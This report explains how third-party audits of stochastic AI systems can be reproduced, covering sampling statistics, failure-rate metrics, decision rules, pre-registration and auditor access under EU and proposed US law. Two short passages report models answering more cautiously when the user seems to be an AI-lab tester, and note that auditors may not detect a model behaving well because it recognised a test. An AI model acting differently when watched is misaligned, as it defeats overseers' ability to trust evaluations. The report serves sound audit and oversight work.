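# Reproducibility standards for third-party audits of stochastic AI systems

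## What it means to reproduce an audit when outputs vary

A third-party audit of an AI system is a test of the system, or a check of its developer's claims about it, by a party independent of the developer. Customers, insurers and regulators rely on these audits because they can seldom examine the system themselves, so they need a way to tell a sound audit from a careless one. In most technical fields, a second competent party can check a test by repeating it and comparing the results. This is harder with language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, because most are stochastic, meaning the same input can lead to different outputs. An auditor who reruns a developer's test prompts will usually get different text, and occasionally a different verdict, even when nobody has made a mistake.

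In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". That September, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit. The most direct guidance for auditors is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. The guidance mainly concerns tests of what models can do and doesn't cover tests of whether they refuse harmful requests, so auditors checking a refusal claim have to adapt it.

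### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model scores every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and software called the decoder picks a token. The model then computes new scores from the text with that token added.

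The formula has one adjustable number, the temperature T. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action, and scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

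| Next action | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, two independent draws from this distribution agree about 47% of the time. Over a long answer the differences compound, since each token changes the text from which the model computes the next. Even if two runs had a 99% chance of agreeing at every step, a 200-token answer would be identical only about 13% of the time. Many of those differences are harmless changes of wording, but others matter, as when one customer in the toy case gets a lookup and another gets a refusal.

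The draw comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence of numbers that look random. The decoder in effect lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains the next number. At temperature 1 in the table, a draw of 0.70 lands on "escalate the case". The same seed gives the same sequence of draws, so sampling is repeatable in principle. Hydari and Iqbal prove this one token at a time. Two copies of a model with the same weights, the same text and the same numerical conditions compute the same probabilities. The same seed gives both copies the same draw, so they add the same token, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. They supply code to demonstrate this with two copies of GPT-2, a small early model, on an ordinary processor. An auditor who reaches a commercial model over the internet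 rarely has that much control over the conditions. Some providers offer a seed setting but promise only their best effort to make outputs repeatable, and outputs can vary even at temperature zero, where the decoder simply takes the top-scoring token.

### Who runs the test

Developers do most of the testing of their own models. The system card released with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 states that Anthropic ran most evaluations in-house and also engaged external evaluators to test versions of the model. Such evaluators provide an outside view, but the developer chooses them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

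Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to be able to define their own metrics instead of validating the developer's. They also ask for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. People disagree about how independent auditors can remain when they work closely with developers. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with a right to publish, the law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

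Who runs a test affects how much a repeated result is worth. A contractor who reruns a test with the developer's code, prompts and grading instructions will reproduce the developer's mistakes along with its findings.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Laboratories distinguish repeatability from reproducibility, using terms from the measurement vocabulary that the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes. Repeatability is how closely results agree under what the JCGM calls a *repeatability condition of measurement*: the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with measurements repeated over a short time. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when the locations, operators and measuring systems differ. For an AI audit, repeatability is then the agreement between runs that one laboratory makes in the same week with the same set-up,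 and reproducibility is the agreement between that laboratory's results and those of another laboratory that applies the same method.

The JCGM adds that a specification should list which conditions changed and which did not. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) applies these definitions to machine learning and states that "repeatability" and "reproducibility" have no meaning until someone specifies the conditions.

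Machine-learning writers often use the words differently. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) defines reproducibility as consistency of results with the same input data, methods, code and conditions, which is close to what a measurement laboratory calls repeatability. The US National Academies use the word in much the same way and reserve "replicability" for studies that collect new data, according to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, used the two terms the other way round until 2020, when it swapped them (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Part of the confusion arose because ACM had cited the metrology vocabulary as its source, but that vocabulary does not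 define replicability, as *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) points out.

A developer who calls a safety result "reproducible" may mean only that rerunning the code gives the same number. The laboratory usage suits audits better because it requires the speaker to state what changed between results.

When outputs are randomly sampled, an audit can be reproduced exactly or statistically. Exact reproduction means regenerating the same outputs token for token. Statistical reproduction means obtaining a result, such as a percentage, that agrees with the first within the stated uncertainty. Exact reproduction is the higher standard for checking where the stored outputs came from, because a match is strong evidence that the reported model and settings produced them. It adds no information about how often the model misbehaves, because the same seed repeats the same draws, and an unusually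 favorable result will recur. Testing a claim about frequency requires fresh draws, which can only agree with the original statistically.

### Three checks on one claim

A developer might claim that its model complies with under 1% of a defined class of harmful requests, such as requests for help building an illegal weapon. Its evidence might be a run of 200 test items, each a different prompt, with one trial (one attempt by the model) per item. In this example, the model complied once, a rate of 0.5%.

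Figures of this size are realistic. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* gives that earlier Anthropic model a score of 99.78% on its harmful-request test, so about 0.2% of responses were in breach. Scores also change between model versions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* reports scores on one OpenAI safety test of 97.1% for GPT-5.2-Thinking, 99.8% for GPT-5.4-Thinking and 96.3% for GPT-5.5, so only GPT-5.4-Thinking would have met a 1% limit on failures.

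The check that takes the least work is to re-score the stored outputs. The auditor takes the 200 answers from the run record (the stored evidence of the run) and grades them again without running the model. This works because scoring and generation are separate steps, a distinction the International Network also draws when it asks evaluators to keep scoring criteria the same across every comparison. Re-scoring can expose a vague grading rule, failed trials left out of the count, or a judge model (a language model that grades another model's outputs) that misclassified a partial answer as a refusal. In the example, the claim would fail if a single compliance had been misread, since two compliances in 200 make exactly 1%. The auditor needs the full outputs and the judge model's logs. If the judge model is stochastic, its grades may shift a little on a second pass.

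Re-scoring cannot detect anything that went wrong before the outputs were saved. For example, the developer may have run the test five times and kept the best result. To detect such problems, the auditor has to re-run the test with the same prompts, model version, scoring method and inference settings (such as temperature and the limit on answer length), but with new random draws. A re-run can reveal a lucky or hand-picked result, or a setting that the developer failed to record. It can also show that the model now on offer behaves differently from the one in the developer's report, but not necessarily why. The International Network warns that two providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

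A re-run uses the same prompts, so it repeats any fault in them. The model may have seen those 200 requests, or similar ones, during training, or the developer may have adjusted its safeguards until these particular requests failed. The International Network describes a related fault in capability testing, tuning a test on the same data that supplies the final score, as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". In an independent re-test, the auditor addresses such faults by writing new requests of the same class, preferably with its own code, and measuring the rate again. ACM currently calls a result "reproduced" if it comes from a re-run with the original materials, and "replicated" if it comes from a re-test with wholly independent materials.

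Re-testing is the strongest of these checks, but its failures are the hardest to interpret. If the auditor's new prompts produce a rate of 3%, the model may be less safe than the developer said, or the auditor may have worded the prompts more skilfully, interpreted the class of requests more broadly, or graded more strictly. An auditor who has already re-scored and re-run the original test can rule out some of these explanations.

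### What a single extra run can show

Suppose the auditor re-runs the 200 prompts once and again finds one compliance. This match is only weak evidence for the claim that the model's true rate is below 1%. Assume for simplicity that every request in the class has the same chance of succeeding. A model with a true rate of exactly 1%, which would make the claim false, would still show one compliance or none in about 40% of such runs, and a model at 2% would do so in about 9%. If the auditor can trust that the developer's figure came from a single honest run, the two results together are better evidence, but a model at 1% would still show one compliance or none in both runs about one time in six. If the developer may have picked its best run, only the auditor's run counts as evidence. A developer who ran the test five times on a model at exactly 1% would have a better than 90% chance of getting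 at least one run with one compliance or none.

A mismatch is not decisive either. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, well within the claim, would show two or more compliances in about a quarter of runs, giving a measured rate of 1% or above. An auditor who treated that result as a refutation would often be wrong. The problem is not limited to rare events. Paskov and colleagues cite an experiment on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, in which ten runs with the same wording and structure gave noisy results.

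Prompts differ in their chance of succeeding, which makes it easier to misread agreement between re-runs. If a model always complies with one of the 200 prompts and never with the other 199, every re-run will give a rate of one in 200, but this agreement doesn't show how many more such prompts exist in the wider class. Repeated trials on the same prompts measure how much the model varies, while testing how well those prompts represent the class requires new ones. An audit therefore needs enough repeated trials and enough prompts, and it needs to report the rate with a range of uncertainty so that readers can judge whether a second result agrees with the first.

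### Reproducible and still wrong

A result can survive all of this and still lack construct validity, which means that the test doesn't measure the concept it is supposed to measure. Paskov and colleagues give a case close to the 1% example. Meta tested the safety of its Llama 3 model by checking how readily it complied with requests for harmful content. But Llama 3's weights were open to download, and anyone could cheaply remove its safeguards by further training. Many laboratories might have confirmed Meta's figure without learning much about the risk from the model once its safeguards were removed. Mowshowitz had a simpler complaint about the 99.8% score for GPT-5.4-Thinking, which he thought was "way too high to represent a realistic test".

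A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In August 2026 the research group Transluce reported, in work that Krywko describes, that frontier models given the same tasks behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. Even a small shift could matter for a claim about a rate below 1%, and repeating the audit would not reveal it if every testing laboratory's prompts carried the same signs of a professional tester. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models.

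## Turning a safety claim into a testable statement

An auditor can't test the statement "this model is safe against weapons requests", because it contains nothing to count. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses measurement theory from the social sciences to identify what such a statement lacks. It needs a criterion for which answers count as failures, a population of requests, the conditions under which people make them, and a rule for combining single outcomes into one figure. Together these define a quantity, which a test result only estimates. An audit also needs a limit to compare the estimate with.

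The developer's 1% claim might then read as follows. If one request is drawn at random from a defined class of weapons requests and a user sends it through the public interface at its default settings, the probability that the answer gives usable help, as defined in a written grading guide, is less than 1%.

Loose wording in any part of a safety claim can change the result. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. A precise definition doesn't help much either if it is unrelated to safety, such as one that counts any answer containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure.

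The conditions have to include the question format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested models on the same items in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and measured safety shifted by about 5 to 20 percentage points on several benchmarks. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a judge model graded the open-ended ones, so the gap reflects the whole test procedure, not a change in the model.

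It also matters whether a claim counts prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, which reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that users experience.

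### Four ways to count failures

Let p be the probability that the model fails on one attempt at a given item. The average failure rate is the mean of p over all items, and the worst item's rate is the largest p. If attempts are independent, the model handles all k attempts at the same item safely with probability (1 − p)ᵏ and fails at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 1% and k at 100, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

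Two models can have the same average failure rate even if their failures are spread differently across test items. Suppose model A fails 1% of attempts on each of 100 items, while model B always fails on one item and never on the other 99.

| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Worst item's failure rate | 1% | 100% |
| At least one failure in 100 attempts at a randomly chosen item | 63% | 1% |
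| All 100 attempts at that item handled safely | 37% | 99% |

Someone who keeps repeating one request will usually bypass model A's safeguards and almost never bypass model B's. Someone who tries each of the 100 items once will bypass model A's safeguards about 63% of the time and model B's every time. A claim about k attempts therefore has to specify whether they repeat one request or try many different ones. Model B is easier to repair because its developer can find the faulty item. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) likewise notes that developers can make targeted fixes when an AI agent fails on a fixed set of tasks, but not when its failures vary from run to run.

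An average failure rate can't be converted into an any-of-k figure without the rates for individual items. For a 1% average and 100 attempts, the any-of-100 figure can be anywhere from 1% to 63%. In an experiment on older Llama 2 models, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average hardly changed across most sampling settings, but the share of prompts with at least one failure in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more prompts had a small chance of failure rather than almost none. They also criticise a published comparison of two attack methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%, because the higher figure in effect counted a prompt as a success if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the lower one allowed a single response. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

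The all-of-k figure suits duties that a system must perform every time, such as asking the user before it spends money. An agent that asks 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of asking 100 times in a row. In tests of dangerous capabilities, "success" means that the model completed the harmful task. There, any-of-k indicates whether the model can do the task at all, and all-of-k indicates whether it can do it reliably.

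Chance inflates worst-item failure rates. If an auditor makes ten attempts at each of model A's 100 items, at least one item will almost certainly show a failure rate of 10% or more, even though each item's true rate is 1%. The auditor should retest a suspicious item before reporting its rate.

None of these metrics accounts for severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) scores the severity of violations separately from their frequency. It also excludes safety from its overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well. An audit can account for severity by setting a separate limit for each grade of harm.

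### Typical use or a determined misuser

Some harms occur without anyone seeking them, such as when a support agent promises a refund that the company doesn't give. For these harms, the right population to test is ordinary traffic, with one attempt per request, and the right metric is the average failure rate because it predicts the total harm. At a 1% rate, a million requests would produce about 10,000 failures.

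In deliberate misuse, a person who wants help with a weapon can choose the wording, retry after a refusal and stop at the first useful answer. The average over single attempts understates that person's chances, so the claim should state how many attempts, k, it allows. Keeping the chance of any failure below 1% over 100 independent attempts requires a failure rate of about 0.01% per attempt, a hundred times stricter than the developer's claim. The International Network likewise recommends mean scores for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment.

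The formula is only a guide, however, because a real misuser learns from each refusal, so the attempts are not independent. Kaur therefore treats the whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or seed and nothing carried over. An auditor who reports the hundred probes as a hundred trials greatly overstates the evidence.

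A campaign that finds nothing also needs a control. Kaur recommends running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the weakness, to learn how often it succeeds. Knowing how often the procedure "succeeds" against an acceptable model is just as important. If both rates are 90%, a failed campaign doesn't help the auditor tell which kind of model they tested.

Evidence about a system's safety in ordinary use doesn't transfer to its safety under attack, or the reverse. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that their content clearly differed, so a low failure rate on those sets can't support a claim about ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic, so it is unknown whether the sets resemble real attacks.

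### Keeping tuning items out of the final test

Auditors usually have to adjust their prompts before a test works properly. Clumsy wording may produce refusals that a more capable user would avoid, which would make the model look safer than it is. The danger is that auditors will choose the wording using the same items on which they measure the failure rate.

Suppose an auditor tries ten wordings on the same 100 items, and the true failure rate is 1% with each wording. If the outcomes are independent, there is a better than even chance that at least one wording will show a failure rate of 3% or more. An auditor who reports that wording's score will overstate the risk. A developer who tests ten equally good safeguard settings in the same way has about a 99% chance of finding at least one with no failures, and will understate the risk by reporting that setting's score. In both cases, the expected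 failure rate on new items is still 1%.

The International Network recommends dividing the items into three non-overlapping sets. Evaluators use two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, which they shouldn't look at until tuning is over. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they suit capability tests better than tests for rare failures. With 200 items, the final test would have 40 to 60, and a model with a 5% failure rate would pass all 60 about one time in 20. An auditor checking a 1% limit on the failure rate should decide the size of the final set first and tune on whatever is left.

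Kaur notes that test writers often generate many prompts from a few templates. All versions of a template should go into the same set. Otherwise, tuning on some versions will affect the final score on near copies, even if the sets are kept in separate files.

### Decision rules and who bears the risk

Suppose the final test gives 6 failures in 1,000 independent trials, a rate of 0.6%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 1.2%, the true failure rate at which such a test would produce six or fewer failures only 5% of the time. Because this bound is above 1%, the result doesn't show that the model meets a 1% limit. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would produce six or fewer failures in about 13% of such tests.

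Whether the model passes depends on the decision rule, which specifies how to account for uncertainty when comparing a result with a limit. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, describes two main kinds. Under simple acceptance, the tester compares the measured value directly with the limit, so 0.6% passes. The other kind uses a guard band, a safety margin that makes the acceptance limit stricter than the limit itself. Requiring the upper bound to fall below 1% has this effect, since it allows at most four failures in 1,000 trials, a measured rate of 0.4%.

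The table gives the chance that a model passes a 1,000-trial test of the claim "under 1%".

| True failure rate | Simple acceptance (9 failures or fewer) | Upper bound below 1% (4 or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | over 99% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 97% | 44% |
| 1.0% | 46% | 3% |
| 1.5% | 7% | under 0.1% |

International guidance on measurement uncertainty defines consumer's risk as the chance of accepting a product that breaks the limit, and producer's risk as the chance of rejecting one that meets it (ISO/IEC, 2012). Simple acceptance leaves customers and the public exposed to models slightly over the limit. The upper-bound rule puts most of the risk on the developer, whose model can have a true rate of 0.5% and still not pass in more than half of audits. More trials would reduce that risk, and the developer is usually better placed than the public to pay for them.

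ILAC's guidelines assign the risk to the recipient of the statement of conformity because the recipient specifies the rule. That works when a factory orders a test for its own use, but when a developer commissions an audit that others will rely on, the people exposed to a false pass may have had no say in the rule.

Simple acceptance can still be reasonable if the uncertainty is small. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from Britain's accreditation body UKAS, requires a limit on the uncertainty. In its example, a vehicle passes if it weighs under 2,200 kg and the uncertainty is no more than 100 kg. UKAS argues that without such a limit, the risk of a wrong decision is uncontrolled and the verdict is "worthless".

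The 95% level is a choice. Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse, and the model is initially judged equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the evidence must shift the odds toward safety by a factor of 100.

A rule can also have a third outcome. With 1,000 trials, an auditor might pass a model with four or fewer failures, fail it with 16 or more, and call anything in between inconclusive. Sixteen is the lowest count at which the 95% lower bound on the failure rate exceeds 1%. Six failures would be inconclusive, which describes the evidence better than a pass or a fail. UKAS gives a similar rule with "retest" as the middle outcome. The auditor has to plan retests in advance, though, because each one, like a developer's extra runs, is another chance to pass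 by luck.

A claim that two systems are equally safe needs a margin, which is the largest difference in either direction that still counts as equal. Gringras set a margin of two percentage points in advance, then compared models used directly with the same models inside scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools, memory or repeated turns. Two scaffolds lowered measured safety by 0.8 points on average. The drop was statistically significant, but its uncertainty range fell within the margin, so these scaffolds counted as equivalent to direct use. A third scaffold lowered measured safety by 7.3 points and did not count as equivalent.

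### Registering the plan before the test

A system with six failures in 1,000 trials passes under one rule but not the other, so anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the count also decides the result. The same is true of choosing the metric, the grading method and the treatment of failed trials. Gringras listed 29 such choices in one study and found that grading refusals by keywords instead of with a judge model would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

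Pre-registration puts the audit plan on record before testing begins. In *PREP-Eval* (2026), a protocol for planning AI evaluations by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, evaluators deposit their goals, methods and analysis plan in a time-stamped repository before they collect data, then explain every departure from the plan in the final report. For an audit, the plan should contain the full claim, the final item set, the number of trials, the grading guide and the decision rule. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, adds a rule that stops testers from quietly dropping bad runs. Every audit they start uses up part of an error allowance fixed in advance, even if they abandon it.

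Publishing the plan could help a developer prepare for the test, so Carro and colleagues allow private registration in such cases. A time stamp can't prove that nobody ran the test beforehand, so they suggest having outside reviewers comment on the plan, since a tester who has already collected the data can't easily accept changes.

Auditors who register a plan can still explore, despite the usual objection that a fixed plan stops them from following up what they notice. This matters because unexpected failures may be the most important ones in safety work. As Carro and colleagues explain, registration makes clear which results the evaluators planned and which they came across later.

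Gringras's study shows how declared departures from a registered plan can help. After registering the study, Gringras realised that one set of items meant to test sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, didn't do so. Gringras added a proper sycophancy test in a declared addendum and kept the original items as a control. The large effect of question format came from a further experiment that Gringras designed after seeing the main results and labelled exploratory, and a rigid plan would have ruled that experiment out.

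An auditor who finds a serious failure outside the plan should report it. One confirmed example refutes a claim that the model never gives such help. The example can't be counted in testing the 1% claim, because the auditor found it by searching rather than by sampling from the registered population. To learn how common the failure is, the auditor can register a second test with new items.

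## What access laws and agreements give the auditor

An auditor can carry out a registered plan only if the developer cooperates. Repeating a developer's test takes six things:

- a fixed model version, so that the model doesn't change between the two tests
- control of the inference settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort
- the raw outputs of the developer's run, including any failed trials
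- the scoring code, with the grading guide and the exact version of any judge model
- a large enough query budget, meaning the number of requests the auditor may send
- the right to publish the result

Re-scoring stored outputs requires only the outputs and the scoring code. A re-run also requires the model version, the settings and the budget. An auditor can run an independent re-test without the developer's outputs or code, but has to keep the new prompts hidden from the developer.

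The number of attempts an auditor is allowed matters most when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, an auditor needs at least 299 independent attempts, even if the model never fails. Developers monitor for misuse and can suspend an ordinary customer account that keeps sending weapons requests, so an auditor using one may lose access before finishing the test.

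### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains some of the most detailed duties on access. It is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act, while others have to show compliance another way. The chapter applies to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the corresponding duties in the Act.

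Appendix 3 of the chapter requires "high scientific and technical rigour" in model evaluations. It lists three parts of that rigour: internal validity (the result doesn't come from a faulty set-up), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and "reproducibility". It doesn't specify how many trials to run or how much two results may differ. The requirement covers the full risk assessment a developer must carry out before releasing a model, but not the lighter tests it runs along the way.

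The Appendix requires evaluation teams to have "adequate" access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the raw scores behind each token, the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Teams also receive test sets, past results and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) where appropriate. Their computing budget must allow for re-runs, and the Appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. An auditor with all of this could re-run most tests, but the developer makes the first judgment about what is adequate or appropriate.

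External evaluators get the same resources. Besides running its own tests, a developer must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". These evaluators must know the risk, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer may not store or analyze their inputs and outputs without permission. This restriction protects unpublished prompts, but it may leave the evaluator with the only copy of the run record.

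A developer can skip external evaluation if it searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The Appendix gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example. The developer can also skip it if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, within a "negligible margin of error". Single runs are noisy, so a model could qualify by luck. Under the Code, developers should add a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error, but the Code doesn't specify the width.

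Appendix 3 gives external evaluators no right to publish. An evaluator who wants one has to negotiate it.

The Commission can also test models itself. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and can request access through the developer's API or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can use this power when a developer's documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate systemic risks. This legal backing for access requests doesn't extend to auditors hired by a customer or an insurer.

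### The FRONTIER Act

The main US proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House discussion draft from June that also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The 269-page draft included a section on third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote it, spent seven weeks revising the parts on AI developers. They sharpened the audit provisions and narrowed the limits on state law, Capitol Releases reports.

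They introduced the new bill on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that in August a co-sponsor was pressing for a committee vote in September. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The FRONTIER Act's audit duties were therefore still proposals.

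The bill provides for two kinds of audit. The more limited one is a yearly compliance audit, which checks whether a large developer has followed its own published safety framework and doesn't have to include any test of a model. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

The bill requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted" auditing methods and to have experience of working with people who understand the safety of advanced models. The developer must provide all the records, staff and systems that are reasonably necessary, but it may forbid the auditor to take notes, copy material or remove anything from its premises. An auditor under those restrictions could re-score outputs on site but couldn't keep a run record for anyone else to check. The developer must keep the audit report for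 as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but the bill doesn't require it to keep the evidence behind the report.

The other audit would apply to very large developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization would judge both whether the developer follows its safety measures and whether those measures are adequate, and would report at least every six months.

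To get a license, a verifier would submit its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, and its staff's technical qualifications. Commerce would set minimum requirements for assessments by regulation. The bill itself contains no rules on sample sizes, uncertainty or scoring. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, sees this flexibility as a strength because methods will change. But unless the regulations prevent it, two licensed verifiers could test the same model in ways that no one can compare.

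A verifier would have stronger rights than a compliance auditor. The developer could impose only security rules that are "narrowly tailored" to protect its secrets, and the verifier would have to describe in its report any material limit on its access. Both parties would have to keep the report and its supporting materials for at least five years. The bill doesn't define those materials, so the regulations would need to specify that they include raw outputs, settings and scoring code.

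The bill mentions reproduction once, where it would let Commerce order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". Commerce could use the same verifier, but if that verifier repeated its own test, the result would show repeatability, not reproducibility. The bill also wouldn't require the developer to keep the tested model available. If the developer had replaced the model, the verifier could re-score the old outputs but couldn't re-run the test.

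### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers (Center Forward, 2026). It doesn't require an independent audit. Johnson reported in October 2026 that California wanted mandatory audits and that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

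*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, puts the laws of New York and Illinois in the same group and describes all three as transparency laws that leave developers "grading their own homework". Its author works at Fathom, which developed the idea of licensed verifiers and so has an interest in that conclusion.

The U.S. House bill would prevent states from imposing new duties on AI developers in this area, including duties to undergo audits or give auditors access. If it passed, states would find it hard to fill a gap in the federal audit rules.

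### Voluntary testing agreements

Much outside testing depends on what developers agree to. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to TokenFeed's *The Government Gets Early Access to AI*. Some of these models have reduced safeguards. Testers need these versions to learn what a model can do, but can't use them to check a claim about how often the released model refuses. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

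Apollo Research (2026), which tests advanced models for signs that they might escape human control, warns that without deeper access than this, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about such risks. Apollo would itself benefit from deeper access, but its concern is fair. An auditor who sees only a model's answers has little chance of telling whether the model behaved well because it recognized a test.

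In the summer of 2025, OpenAI ran its safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic ran its own on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models for the tests, and both published their findings in August. Because each used its own tests, the exchange was closer to a re-test than a re-run. OpenAI cautioned against exact comparisons because the companies had different access to the models and each knew its own models better. Although a competitor isn't a disinterested auditor, the exchange showed that competitors can agree on access and publication.

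The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of third-party assessment in its published practices. Confirmatory assessments check how a developer ran its tests and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. Robustness assessments use independent methods. Re-scoring fits the confirmatory kind and re-testing the robustness kind, so a developer that announces a "third-party assessment" should say which kind it commissioned. Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how thorough the assessment is, so an auditor can't use the practices to demand a robustness assessment.

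### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. On September 18, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the heads of several testing organizations. They want developers to:

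- use evaluators that have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no pay that depends on their findings
- bring in several organizations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree
- allow evaluators to publish their methods, findings and evidence, and to speak directly to the board
- protect evaluators from lawsuits and loss of funding in retaliation for unflattering results
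- give evaluators the same access as senior staff who do comparable work

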